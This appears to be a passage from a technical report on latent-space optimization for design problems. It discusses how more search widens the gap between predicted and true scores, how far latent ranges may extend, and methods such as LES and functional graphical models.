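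More searching also widened the gap between the predicted and true scores without improving the designs. In the original nine variables, increasing the number of CMA-ES evaluations from 540 to 5,000 raised the predicted score from 0.867 to 0.922, but the true score went from 0.788 to 0.781. With only ten targets, that small drop could be due to chance.

### How far a latent search may go

A latent space protects against bad designs only where the decoder works well. According to *Search at the Cost of Sampling* (2026), if the range allowed for each latent variable is too wide, most of the space is "dead spaces" that the decoder handles poorly, and if it is too narrow, the search can miss the best designs. The problem gets worse with more latent variables, because doubling each variable's range multiplies the volume by 16 with four variables and by 65,536 with sixteen.

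Other researchers report the same difficulty. In *CircuitVAE* (2024), ordinary gradient descent in a latent space of circuits found designs far from the training data that had low predicted costs but high actual costs. Further restricting the search fixed this. *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS* (2025) describes how hard it is to set a range that includes the best molecules but excludes chemically invalid ones.

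*Mitigating over-exploration in latent space optimization using LES* (Ronen, Humayun and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem without changing the number of variables. The method uses the trained decoder to estimate how realistic a latent code is and steers the search toward realistic ones. Across 22 autoencoders and five tasks, the method always improved the quality of the solutions while keeping their scores high.

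Limiting what the score model can express may also help. *Functional Graphical Models* (Kuba, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) writes the score as a sum of parts that each depend on only a few variables. If a design has 41 variables with ten possible values each, a general score model might need data covering $10^{41}$ combinations, while a part that depends on three variables needs data on only 1,000.

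The tests used artificial problems with 11 to 41 underlying variables. Gradient ascent on the designs themselves soon produced invalid ones. Searching a latent space with the divided score found better designs than searching it with an ordinary score, and the advantage grew with the number of variables. Both latent searches could adjust the same variables, so the improvement came from the structure of the score model.
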